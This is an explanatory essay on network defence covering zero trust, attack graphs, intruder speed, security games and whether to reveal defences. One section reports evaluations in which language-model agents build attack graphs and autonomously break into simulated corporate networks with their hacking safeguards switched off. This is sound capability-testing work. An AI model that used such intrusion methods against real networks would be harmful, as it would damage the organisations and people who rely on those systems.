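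### Operation Aurora and Google's response

In the summer of 2009, attackers began breaking into 20 to 30 high-tech companies through a flaw in the Internet Explorer browser, according to The Washington Times (2010). Security researchers called the campaign Operation Aurora. Dark Reading's *Spear-Phishing Attacks Out Of China Targeted Source Code, Intellectual Property* describes how the attackers sent tailored emails to get access to the companies' source code. A firewall normally lets employees read email and visit websites, so it offers little protection against attacks that arrive through either.

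Google noticed the intrusion in mid-December 2009. In *A new approach to China*, published on 12 January 2010, it announced that the attack had come from China and that the attackers had stolen intellectual property. Another company, Adobe, had learned of the attacks only on 2 January. According to a passage republished in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A new approach to China*, Google believed the attackers also wanted to read the email of Chinese human rights activists but had failed. It also found that other people had been routinely reading dozens of activists' accounts without breaching Google's defences.

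Google responded to the Aurora attack by redesigning its own network, according to BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a website about the new design. The central change was to stop granting privileges to computers just because they were on the company network, as Monsch and Wagener of Google's security team explained in an early conference talk, *Enterprise Architecture Beyond the Perimeter*. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) gives mobile staff and cloud services as reasons for the change and does not mention Aurora, so the attack was probably the trigger but not the only cause.

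Under BeyondCorp, an engineer in a Google office goes through the same checks as one in a coffee shop. Every company application can be reached from the internet, but only through a gateway called an access proxy. To open the code review program, for example, the engineer needs a password, a second proof of identity, and a Google-managed laptop with a certificate that identifies it, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. The system also checks the person's job and the condition of the laptop on every request.

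### The Jericho Forum and zero trust

A group of corporate security chiefs had been calling for such changes since 2003, when they founded the Jericho Forum, named after the biblical city whose walls fell. They argued that business had already made the perimeter porous, because partners needed access, employees worked off site, and every arrangement meant another exception in the firewall. Simmonds, one of the founders, recalled that the drug company AstraZeneca had 137,000 active network addresses behind its firewall and about 2,500 firewall rules, none of them documented.

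The Jericho Forum accepted in its 2007 "commandments" that firewalls could still provide basic protection, but it wanted each system and piece of data to have its own protection as well. One of the group's favourite examples was a cash box that makes its banknotes worthless by spraying them with ink when a thief opens it. Encryption can likewise make stolen data worthless. The Target thieves read unencrypted card details from the tills' memory, but the PINs they took were encrypted.

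Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced on 29 October that the forum had completed its mission and was closing. The thieves entered Target's network two weeks later. Most security specialists may have accepted the argument by then, but rebuilding a large network takes much longer.

The alternative builds on two older ideas, segmentation and least privilege. Segmentation divides a network into zones, with a check at each border. Spencer and Pizio point out that a firewall in a building keeps a fire inside one room, while a network firewall is supposed to keep attackers out. Segmentation returns to the original purpose of containing the damage. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access needed for the job.

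Suppose a company divides 1,000 machines into twenty equal zones. An intruder who breaks into one machine can then reach only the fifty in its zone before having to pass another check. But if one administrator password opens every zone, an intruder who steals it can reach all 1,000.

Zero trust, a term coined by the analyst John Kindervag, takes both ideas further. Rose and colleagues define it as a collection of concepts for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request, assuming an attacker is already in the network. They compare the perimeter to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is treated as safe. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource. A "policy engine" decides whether to allow a request, a "policy administrator" orders the connection opened or closed, and an "enforcement point" in front of the resource carries out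 the order.

Their guide sets out seven principles:

1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect.
2. Secure all communication, wherever it starts.
3. Grant access to one resource for one session at a time.
4. Base each decision on current facts about the user, the device and their behaviour.
5. Monitor the condition of every device.
6. Check identity and permission before allowing access, and keep checking.
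7. Collect information about the network and use it to improve the rules.

### What it costs and where it breaks

Google had to list all its devices and adapt its applications one by one. Before moving an employee's computer to the new network, engineers monitored it for thirty days to see what would stop working. If at least 99.99 percent of its traffic would have passed the new rules, they enforced those rules for another thirty days as a trial. Employees whose work did not yet fit the rules could ask for temporary exemptions, and in 2014 Google had no solution for some older programs. Google's *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* adds that the move needed help desks, tools to explain why the system had refused someone access, and an internal publicity campaign. Few companies have Google's engineering resources, and Rose and colleagues expect most to run a mixture of zero trust and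 perimeter defence.

Even a strict system has to let people do their jobs, so someone who steals a personnel officer's laptop and credentials may be able to open the staff database. The access rules are also valuable to an attacker, because they show which accounts can open which data. If the policy engine fails or an administrator makes a mistake in its rules, the whole company may be unable to work.

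The most serious weakness is that every check now depends on the system that establishes who people are. In many companies this is Active Directory, Microsoft's central record of accounts and permissions. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from the Google-owned security company Mandiant, calls identity "the new perimeter" and describes how attackers take over the systems that manage it. Some exploited configuration mistakes to create administrator accounts that bypassed the second proof of identity. Others locked defenders out of their emergency accounts. Mandiant advises companies to plan for losing the entire identity system. The Jericho Forum had warned in 2007 that without independent control over keys and permissions, the chain of trust would always have a weak link at the top.

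### How fast intruders move

All the measurements in this table come from companies that sell security services, and each company counts only what it saw. They cover 2025, except that the Sophos data runs from November 2024 to October 2025.

| Measure | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off from the group that breaks in to a second group, median | 22 seconds | Mandiant |
| First access to movement onto another system, criminal groups, average | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
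| First access to an attempt on Active Directory, median | 3.4 hours | Sophos |
| Time undetected, median | 3 days | Sophos |
| Time undetected, median | 14 days | Mandiant |
| Time undetected, espionage cases, median | 122 days | Mandiant |
| Time undetected, cases involving the Brickstorm backdoor, average | 393 days | Mandiant |

The two overall medians differ partly because the companies have different customers. Sophos drew 84 percent of its 661 cases from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, many of which already paid Sophos to watch their networks. Mandiant investigates more espionage, where the intruder wants to stay hidden. Neither company can count intrusions that nobody has found, so the true median times are probably longer.

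Intruders have become faster at moving from the first machine they compromise to others. The fastest case CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds. The previous Sophos study put the median time before an attempt on Active Directory at 11 hours, according to SecurityBrief UK. Detection has not improved to match, and Mandiant's median time to detect an intrusion rose from 11 days to 14. The attackers were still mostly humans using ordinary tools. Sophos could confirm only one use of generative AI by an attacker in its cases that year, a fake video.

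A defender who must decide within half an hour will often be too late, especially as criminals launched 88 percent of the ransomware in the Sophos cases outside business hours. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Segmentation helps because the borders between zones are already closed when the intruder arrives.

### Does segmentation reduce the damage?

The Target case suggests that separating parts of a network would limit what an intruder can reach. If the billing system had been completely separate from the tills, the contractor's password would have exposed only some invoices and project files, and the thieves would have needed another way to reach the card data. But the Senate staff inferred that the separation was poor largely because the thieves succeeded, with some support from a former employee who thought the billing system was probably not fully isolated.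 An assessor had approved the part of the network that handled card data only weeks before the theft. The case therefore shows how much damage an intruder can do after crossing between zones, but it is weaker evidence of how often effective separation would stop one.

Rose and colleagues state that zero trust prevents a compromised account from moving through the network. This is a design goal, and they give no measurements of how well the design achieves it. They also say that attackers' responses to zero trust need more research.

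Mandiant's investigators found ransomware groups deleting backups and attacking the systems that companies needed for recovery, so that victims had to pay the ransom or rebuild. They recommend a separate recovery network with its own accounts, and offline or unalterable copies of the most important systems. This advice comes from experience with break-ins, not from a comparison of companies with and without segmented networks, but the reasoning for offline copies is strong because an attacker with a stolen password still can't reach a copy that is disconnected from the network. Offline copies do go out of date, though, and someone has to reconnect them to update them.

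## Attack graphs and automated search for a way in

An intruder who gets past a firewall usually has to go through several machines to reach anything valuable. An attack graph is a diagram of the steps the intruder could take, and each path to the goal is a possible attack. Defenders use attack graphs to decide which weaknesses to fix first, and intruders can use the same diagrams to choose a route.

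Each node in the diagram is a situation the intruder can be in, such as controlling an ordinary employee's account on one office computer. Each edge is an arrow from one node to another that represents a single step. A step has preconditions, which must be true before the intruder can take it, and effects, which are true afterwards. For example, logging in with a stolen password requires the password and a connection to a machine that accepts it. The effect is control of an account on that machine, which may be a precondition for another step. The goal is the node the intruder wants to reach and the defender wants to block.

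### From Sandia to BloodHound

Researchers introduced attack graphs in the 1990s, and the method became popular in the early 2000s, according to the survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023). *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Swiler and Phillips, 1998) describes an early system from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The system finds the paths with the highest chance of success or the least effort for the attacker. Its inputs, listed in Swiler's *A graph-based network-vulnerability analysis system*, are a database of common attacks broken into small steps, the layout and settings of the network, and a profile of the attacker. The profile matters because a dishonest employee starts from a different node than a stranger on the internet. Defenders could also change a setting in the model and see how the easiest paths changed before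 changing the real network.

At the time, red teams, specialists who attack an organisation at its request to test it, drew most attack graphs by hand. This became impractical above about a hundred nodes. In 2002 Oleg Sheyner and colleagues automated the job in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*. They used model checking, in which a program goes through every state a system can reach and checks whether a given rule always holds, such as that no intruder ever controls the customer database. If the rule can fail, the program produces an attack, which is a sequence of steps that breaks the rule. All such sequences together make up the attack graph.

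But the number of states grows very fast. Thirty facts that can each be true or false allow about a billion combinations. MulVAL, a system from the mid-2000s, avoids this by working with single facts instead of complete states. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (Stevanovic and Wachter, 2026) explains how it works. MulVAL starts with facts about the network, such as which machines can connect to each other and which programs have known flaws. It then applies rules of the form "if these facts are true, the intruder gains this ability". Each new ability may allow further rules to apply, and the program stops when no rule adds anything new. The method assumes that intruders never lose an ability they have gained, so if there are thirty possible facts, the program has to derive at most thirty.

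MulVAL accepts its list of flaws without verifying it. Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that it does not check whether an attack would work on the actual machine.

The best-known tool of this kind today is probably BloodHound, which maps the accounts and permissions in a company's Active Directory. It can show the shortest chain of permissions from an ordinary account to an administrator's. Intruders use BloodHound to find such chains, and administrators use it to find and break them. *Thinking in Graphs* (Dos Santos, 2026) quotes John Lambert's 2015 remark that "defenders think in lists; attackers think in graphs." A list that ranks weaknesses by severity may put a minor one near the bottom, even if it is the first step on the only path to the attacker's goal.

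### The cheapest path, and the next cheapest

Suppose an intruder starts at S and wants to reach G, with machines A, B and C in between. Moving from S to A takes 2 hours, S to B 3, A to C 2, B to C 2, C to G 4 and A to G 7.

A standard program for this problem works outwards from S and records the shortest route it has found to each node. It can reach A in 2 hours and B in 3. Reaching C takes 4 hours through A or 5 through B, so the program keeps the route through A. Reaching G takes 8 hours through C or 9 directly from A. The shortest path is therefore S–A–C–G, at 8 hours.

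The same method can find the attack most likely to succeed. If the three steps on a path work with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and independently of each other, the whole path works 36 percent of the time. Because the method adds the weights of the steps rather than multiplying them, the analyst gives each step a weight of −log *p*, where *p* is its probability of success. The path with the lowest total weight is then the one most likely to succeed.

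Now suppose the defenders see that A→C is on the best path and close it.

| Path | Cost at first | After closing A→C | After closing C→G and A→G |
|---|---|---|---|
| S–A–C–G | 8 | closed | closed |
| S–B–C–G | 9 | 9 | closed |
| S–A–G | 9 | 9 | closed |

The intruder runs the search again and finds two paths that take 9 hours. This replanning takes a computer a fraction of a second on a graph this small. The defenders have completely blocked the best route and delayed the intruder by one hour. As with the guarded subway station in Brown and colleagues' work, how much the protection helps depends on how good the attacker's next-best option is.

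Closing any single edge leaves at least one path open, because S–A–G and S–B–C–G have no step in common. The defenders therefore need to close two. Closing A→G and C→G ends every path, because no other edge leads into G.

A set of edges whose removal separates the start from the goal is called a cut, and a cut with the fewest possible edges is a minimum cut. The edges S→A and S→B form another minimum cut in this example. Computers can find minimum cuts quickly even in very large graphs.

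Choosing real security measures is harder because one measure often removes several edges. If S→A and B→C both depend on the same stolen password, changing that password ends every path at once. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing show that finding the smallest set of measures that keeps an attacker from the goal is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. They instead use standard approximations, which find a good set of measures but not always the smallest.

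Defenders often cannot close an edge because employees need the same connection for their work, but they can still make it slower to attack. Interdiction means using limited resources to make the attacker's best remaining path as difficult as possible, assuming the attacker will see the changes and replan.

Suppose the defenders can add five hours of delay. If they put all of it on C→G, the intruder can take S–A–G and finish in nine hours. If they put three hours on C→G and two on A→G, the fastest path takes eleven hours. An intruder with only ten hours before the staff return then cannot finish in time, although every path is still open.

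### What complicates the search

The example assumes that the intruder has a complete and accurate map, but real intruders discover most of the network as they go. Suppose an intruder reaches A after 2 hours and only then learns that A→C is closed. Going directly to G takes 7 more hours, while starting again from S through B takes 9, so the intruder goes directly and finishes after 9 hours in total. But if the defenders notice the intruder at A and close A→G as well, the intruder has to start again and finishes after 11 hours. An intruder who had known about both closures beforehand would have gone through B and finished after 9 hours. A defender who changes the network during an attack can therefore waste work the intruder has already done, which a fixed defence cannot do to someone who knows where it is.

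The risk of detection changes which path is best. If every step carries a 20 percent chance of discovery, an intruder stays hidden 51 percent of the time on the three-step path S–A–C–G and 64 percent of the time on the two-step path S–A–G. A cautious intruder would choose the two-step path even though it takes an hour longer.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, treat this as a game. The intruder is already somewhere in the network and advances an average of two steps between inspections, while the defender checks machines at random. Their software calculates how often the defender should check each machine to minimise the intruder's best chance of success.

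The most serious problem for defenders is an edge missing from the graph. Suppose a program on B has an unreported flaw that lets an intruder reach G directly in 6 hours. Cutting C→G and A→G then no longer works, because the path S–B–G is open and takes 9 hours. Closing S→A and S→B would still have stopped the intruder, but only until someone found a new step out of S. A cut protects the goal only if the list of edges is complete, and no list of known flaws can guarantee that. Defenders can remove some unknown edges without finding them, for instance by disconnecting a machine from the network.

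### Language models as graph builders

Experts used to spend a lot of time writing the facts and rules for an attack graph. In several papers from 2026, language models do some of this work. Most of these papers test the graph more thoroughly than they test any attack based on it.

*CVE2AP* (Cui, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) uses language models to turn published descriptions of software flaws into formal steps with preconditions and effects. A planner then checks whether the steps lead to the goal and sends any errors back to the model. At best, 86.9 percent of the results had correct syntax and 78.6 percent let the planner reach the goal. Another language model rated up to 93.1 percent as correct in meaning, which is weaker evidence than a human expert's verdict. Each result covers only one flaw, so somebody still has to combine them into a path through a whole network.

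Stevanovic and Wachter used language models to write new rules for MulVAL and fed it the output of ordinary security scanners. In all 54 web-security exercises they tried, the system produced at least one path to a goal, in a median of 24.9 seconds. But on average it found only 53.7 percent of the relevant flaws, and 83.9 percent of its paths were irrelevant. It found all the relevant flaws in 51.9 percent of the exercises. Because that figure is so close to the average, it probably found none in most of the others. A graph with a path to the goal can therefore look complete and still be useless. Stevanovic and Wachter did not test whether the graphs helped an AI agent.

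Tung and colleagues, who work for the Singapore Armed Forces, needed realistic attacks for a cyber defence exercise with 46 machines. Experts had needed up to 30 person-months to prepare two attack paths. The team first tried two existing AI tools, both running on a language model from September 2025. In three runs each, the tools found machines and possible flaws, but neither achieved any lateral movement from one machine to another.

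The team then built AEGIS, which has full access to the network. It scans every machine, looks up known flaws and tests each possible step separately, so the graph contains only steps that have worked. It joins these steps into a path using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries different sequences and spends more time on those that have gone well so far. In the exercise, participants rated its attacks about as highly as human-made ones for learning, engagement, believability and challenge. Preparation took days instead of months. But an outside attacker would not have full access, so Tung and colleagues show what a search can do with a nearly complete map.

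Only Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report whether a graph made an AI attacker more successful. Their software builds a small graph from the agent's record of its own actions and gives the agent a short summary of the most promising paths. The graphs had 6 to 15 nodes, and 70 to 90 percent of the nodes matched those that experts had drawn. On a simulated network with one flaw, known since 2014, the agent's success rate rose from 20.0 to 42.9 percent. The experiment had only 44 runs, so chance could explain much of the difference. The lead researchers also work for a company that develops the agent.

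Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran contests in which each team had to attack and defend. One team's attacking and defending agents shared a single graph, while the other team's agents had separate graphs. The team with the shared graph won 55 percent of the matches and lost 15 percent.

Dos Santos uses a graph as an agent's memory. During a long attack, a language model has to reread a growing record of its findings and may miss connections between distant entries. In his trial on an invented network, a single query to a graph database returned an eight-step path and cut the text the model had to read by about 98 percent. He presents this single run only as an illustration.

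### How far AI models get on simulated networks

The most capable models have made rapid progress without being given an attack graph. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Humans need about 20 hours to complete it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The network was small, with weak security and no active defenders. AISI had planted a route for the model to find, and did not penalise it for steps that would have set off alarms.

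Later tests put more weight on replanning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes scenarios in which a model has to adapt and recover when a step fails. The average success rate was 27 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges in a separate set based on real software and hardware. In October the consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on unfamiliar industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models found other routes when blocked and met every objective in eight scenarios.

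AISI meanwhile spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on its machines. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no planted route. The models' only guidance was their objective, to gain administrative control of the research section.

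AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Searching a finished attack graph finds only paths through steps that somebody has already listed, whereas these models were working out new steps. The experts who designed the network had tried to leave no way in, so their attack graph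 would presumably have had no path to the goal.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI was watching the network or responding. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

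A mistake in the setup, which a design review had missed, also gave them extra starting access. They had no login details, but they could reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines on the network's perimeter. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes this as in effect starting from a foothold inside. In an attack graph, the mistake would be an extra edge from the start into the interior.

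The result is therefore strong evidence that these models can find their way through a well-built network from a foothold, but much weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. It also doesn't show how well they would do if every step risked discovery. Intruders typically went unnoticed for three to fourteen days in the security companies' figures for 2025, so a fifteen-hour attack might often be over before anyone reacted. But a model that runs many experiments on a live network could set off more alarms than a human with a stolen password. And because AISI told the models to attack, the test measured their ability, not whether AI agents are inclined to work around restrictions.

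AISI describes the result as a lower bound, since better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could all improve it. According to Thesis9, some runs in the next version will start outside the network and others from a foothold inside it, so that AISI can measure the break-in separately from later movement through the network.

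## When to reveal a defence and when to hide it

Hiding a defence can keep attackers from planning a route around it, but some defenders choose to reveal theirs. Governments invite reporters to film their new border obstacles, and cryptographers publish their ciphers in full.

One reason to reveal a defence is that a secret one deters nobody. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) opens with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but an American general sends his bombers before the Soviets announce it. Openness also lets outsiders point out mistakes before an enemy exploits them, and it reassures allies that a country is preparing to hold its ground.

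Hiding a defence keeps attackers from planning around it. In Brown and colleagues' model of the Arizona border, the defenders detected infiltrators far more often with hidden measures than with visible ones. Attackers who discover a defence halfway through an attack may also have no time to change their plan. But a defence can be kept so secret that it protects nobody, as Window was while the British held it back.

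### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second, as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands "without inconvenience". The mathematician Claude Shannon put this more briefly as "The enemy knows the system", quoted in Knowino's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. Users need to hide only the key, a short piece of information that controls how the cipher scrambles their messages.

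Kerckhoffs's third requirement, that the correspondents must be able to change the key whenever they like, helps to explain the second. An army that loses a key can issue another the same day, but one that depends on a secret method has to replace the whole system when the enemy learns the method.

The key also has to be hard to guess. If a cipher replaces each letter with a number and the key is only the starting point in the alphabet, there are 26 keys, and anyone who knows the method can try them all in minutes. A modern 128-bit cipher has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A computer testing a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all, even if its owner knew exactly how the cipher worked.

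The principle tells designers to assume that the enemy already has the cipher, but it does not require them to publish it. Computer programmers have turned this into the much broader slogan "there is no security through obscurity", which soldiers have good reason to doubt. A minefield has no key to change, so if the enemy gets the map, the owner has to lay the mines again somewhere else.

### The first attack and the thousandth

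In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), the law professor Peter Swire, formerly the Clinton administration's chief adviser on privacy, tried to work out when each side is right. He uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may well catch the first trespasser who comes down the path, but it will not catch that person twice, and it will catch nobody else if the first victim warns the others. The value of hiding a defence therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn each time and whether they tell one another.

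Computer attackers usually do well on all these counts. Suppose a program has twelve ways in, and its designer has booby-trapped eleven of them so that using any one permanently freezes the program. An attacker with one copy has a one in twelve chance of choosing the safe way in, but an attacker with twelve copies can try them all and then post the answer online. When Swire was writing, the US military reported more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers. An assault on a fortress, by contrast, is expensive and dangerous, and the attackers may get only one attempt.

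But even a defence that faces only one attack can lose its secrecy beforehand if many people know about it. The Germans got blueprints of Eben-Emael from a subcontractor before their glider attack.

Defenders can make a known trick work again by changing it. In Swire's example, the owner fills in some pits and digs others at unpredictable times, so a map from last week becomes useless. Unlike a pit, a hidden camera can go unnoticed even after an intruder has walked past it many times.

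*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) also considers how much disclosure helps defenders, who may learn of a flaw or how to fix it. This gives four cases.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: secrecy hardly matters | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: weigh the two effects |

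An army can send a correction down the chain of command without telling the enemy, but a software company with millions of customers normally has to announce a flaw to get people to fix it, which also alerts attackers.

Aitel (2004), a computer security specialist replying to Swire on a mailing list, objected that physical and computer security differ in kind, because people notice when someone steals a chair but may not know when someone has broken into their computer. This makes Swire's reasoning harder to apply, though it doesn't refute it, since a company may still be relying on a secret that intruders learned months ago.

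### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

A defender can reveal part of a defence and hide the rest. A security game is a mathematical model of this problem in which the defender first commits to a policy, and the attacker studies it and then picks the best target. Economists call any game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. The policy can include random choices, so the attacker may know how often a guard stands at each door without knowing where the guard is today.

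Suppose one guard can protect either target A, worth 4 to an attacker, or target B, worth 2. The attacker gets nothing from a guarded target. If the guard always stands at A, the attacker goes to B and gets 2.

Now let the guard stand at A with probability *p*, and at B the rest of the time. An attack on A gains 4(1 − *p*) on average, and an attack on B gains 2*p*. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the defender wants to make the larger one as small as possible. It is smallest when the two are equal, so 4(1 − *p*) = 2*p*, which gives *p* = 2/3.

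| Share of days at A | Gain from attacking A | Gain from attacking B | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Two thirds | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Half | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Guarding A two thirds of the time, instead of always, cuts the attacker's average gain by a third, from 2 to 4/3, with the same single guard. The defender could publish these odds without losing anything, because the attacker can't average more than 4/3 at either target. Tossing a fair coin each morning to place the guard would be no better than always guarding A, since A is worth more and needs protection more often.

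The guard's location each day does have to stay secret. If someone leaks it every morning, the attacker gets 2 on days when the guard is at A and 4 on days when the guard is at B, an average of 8/3. That is worse for the defender than keeping the guard at A every day. A regular rotation of two days at A and one at B has the same weakness, because an attacker who spots the pattern can wait for the third day and take 4.

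An owner can sometimes move what is inside a fixed structure, even though walls and ditches cannot move overnight. President Carter's plan to move MX missiles among desert shelters relied on this.

### Patrols in Los Angeles

In August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a security game to decide where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and in November they began using one for their dog patrols. Pita, Jain and colleagues describe the program, called ARMOR, in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. It takes estimates of what different kinds of attackers would gain at each place, calculates how often each possible arrangement should be used, and then draws a schedule at random according to those odds. With two checkpoints and three roads, for example, it might choose the two most important roads 70 percent of the time and each of the other pairs 15 percent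 of the time. Officers can overrule the program if they have a reason, but it warns them when their changes distort the odds.

Before ARMOR, the police kept a single checkpoint on one road all day and followed a fixed, repeating sequence. An attacker could have worked out where the next checkpoint would be, as Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*. Newspapers and television stations covered the new system widely. Its designers did not mind, because they had assumed from the start that attackers would observe the policy.

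In the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six teams that chose terminals completely at random. This comparison assumes that the estimates of each target's value are right and that attackers behave as the model predicts, so the researchers also paid volunteers to play a game about stealing gold from pirates. ARMOR's schedules beat uniformly random ones in every version of the game, including those in which players could not see the pirates' policy.

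In January 2009, seven stops at the airport turned up firearms, 22 of them in a single stop. Pita and colleagues had already cautioned that checkpoint arrests were not a controlled experiment, and nobody can count the attackers who stayed away. A larger budget also let the police run several checkpoints at once instead of one, so they would probably have found more weapons under the old sequence too.

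A better test took place in 2013 on the Los Angeles Metro, where officers patrolled for passengers without tickets. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that the first game-theoretic patrol schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers. The researchers rebuilt the scheduling program to allow for interruptions and compared it over 21 days with a random schedule that officers could adjust using their own knowledge. The game-theoretic patrols caught significantly more fare dodgers.

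In *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), Kraus considers this the only such system that anyone had truly evaluated in the field, because researchers cannot run controlled experiments on real terrorists. Kraus helped to develop the system, and Milind Tambe, who led the research, later co-founded a company in the same area, according to MIRI's *Milind Tambe on game theory in security applications*. The Metro trial is still good evidence that calculated odds put officers in more useful places. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who watches for months before a single attempt.

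### When protection gives something away

In the guard example, announcing the odds does no harm, and it can help if attackers can choose not to attack. In Pita and colleagues' model, one of the two types of attacker gave up once there were two checkpoints, but only because that attacker knew about them.

Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, studies a defender who must divide resources among several places without knowing which of them the attacker values most. The attacker sees the allocation before choosing a target. In this model the defender does better if the allocation is public rather than secret, because visible protection steers the attacker towards other places and the defender can plan for that, sometimes by deliberately leaving one place undefended.

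The argument for openness is weaker when the defender knows something the attacker doesn't. The political scientist Robert Powell modelled a defender who privately knows which sites are vulnerable. Strengthening the weakest site may reveal which one it is, so hiding the weakness can matter more than repairing it.

In an invented example, two depots are equally valuable and look identical, but an attack would succeed 20 percent of the time at one and 80 percent at the other. An attacker who cannot tell them apart picks either and succeeds 50 percent of the time on average. The owner then posts a guard at the weak depot, which cuts the chance of success there to 50 percent. If the attacker sees the guard and guesses the reason, the weak depot is still the better target and the attack still succeeds half the time, so the owner has paid for a guard and gained nothing. If the owner had hidden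 the guard, the attacker would have kept choosing blindly, and the average would have fallen to 35 percent.

In *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium*, Zhuang and Bier (2011) modelled a defender who can tell the truth, lie or stay silent about where its resources are. They found that secrecy or deception can be the best choice when the defender has private information. In their earlier model, where both sides knew everything relevant about each other, truthful disclosure was always at least as good as secrecy. The two results are compatible. A defender with nothing to hide except the allocation itself can usually show it safely, while one with an unrepaired weakness should worry about what the allocation reveals. But all these results are theoretical and assume that attackers draw the right inference from what they see, whereas a visible guard might simply deter a careless attacker.

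### Showing a capability to a rival state

States face the same choice over secret military capabilities. A capability can impress a rival only if it is revealed, but the rival may then develop a countermeasure. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that earlier scholars exaggerated the case for concealment, especially in long peacetime competitions, when a state may want political influence more than an advantage in war.

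They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can potentially be duplicated and if the rival may not be able to counter it. The second condition resembles Kerckhoffs's requirement, since a state loses little by revealing a capability that still works once the rival knows about it. The first makes sense if the state has something similar in reserve for when the revealed version stops working. Window met neither condition in 1942, and the British also feared that the Germans would copy it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss this risk of helping a technology spread by revealing it in *Correspondence*.

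A state can also reveal only part of a capability. Mahnken suggests in *Selective Disclosure* that an incomplete picture may lead a rival to spend money countering a capability it has misunderstood. The risk, presumably, is that allies and taxpayers get the same incomplete picture.

### LoJack, a secret that protects strangers

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. If someone steals the car, the police can switch on the signal and follow it. As with the guard, the defence's existence is public but its location is secret. Thieves may know that some cars in a city carry trackers, but they cannot tell which, because nothing on the outside of a car shows that it has one.

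The system went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached twelve American markets by the end of 1994. Because it spread gradually, the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt could measure its effect by comparing how car theft changed in places with and without it. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, they contrast it with visible precautions such as deadbolt locks, which may only send a burglar to the neighbours. A hidden tracker does not make its owner's car any less likely to be stolen than the car next to it. Any fall in theft therefore benefits all car owners, most of whom have not paid for a tracker.

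Car theft fell by 50 percent in Boston after LoJack arrived, by 35 percent in Newark and by almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*. These before-and-after figures include the effects of anything else that changed in those cities. Ayres and Levitt found that other crimes hardly changed, which makes better policing in general a less likely explanation, but other measures aimed at car thieves could still have contributed.

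They estimated that one more LoJack in a high-crime area brought society benefits worth fifteen times its cost, and that the buyer received less than a tenth of those benefits. Few drivers bought one, as one would expect when most of the benefit goes to strangers. The estimate is surprisingly large for a device in so few cars, but it is easier to believe if tracked cars often led the police to workshops full of other stolen cars, or to professional thieves who would have stolen many more.

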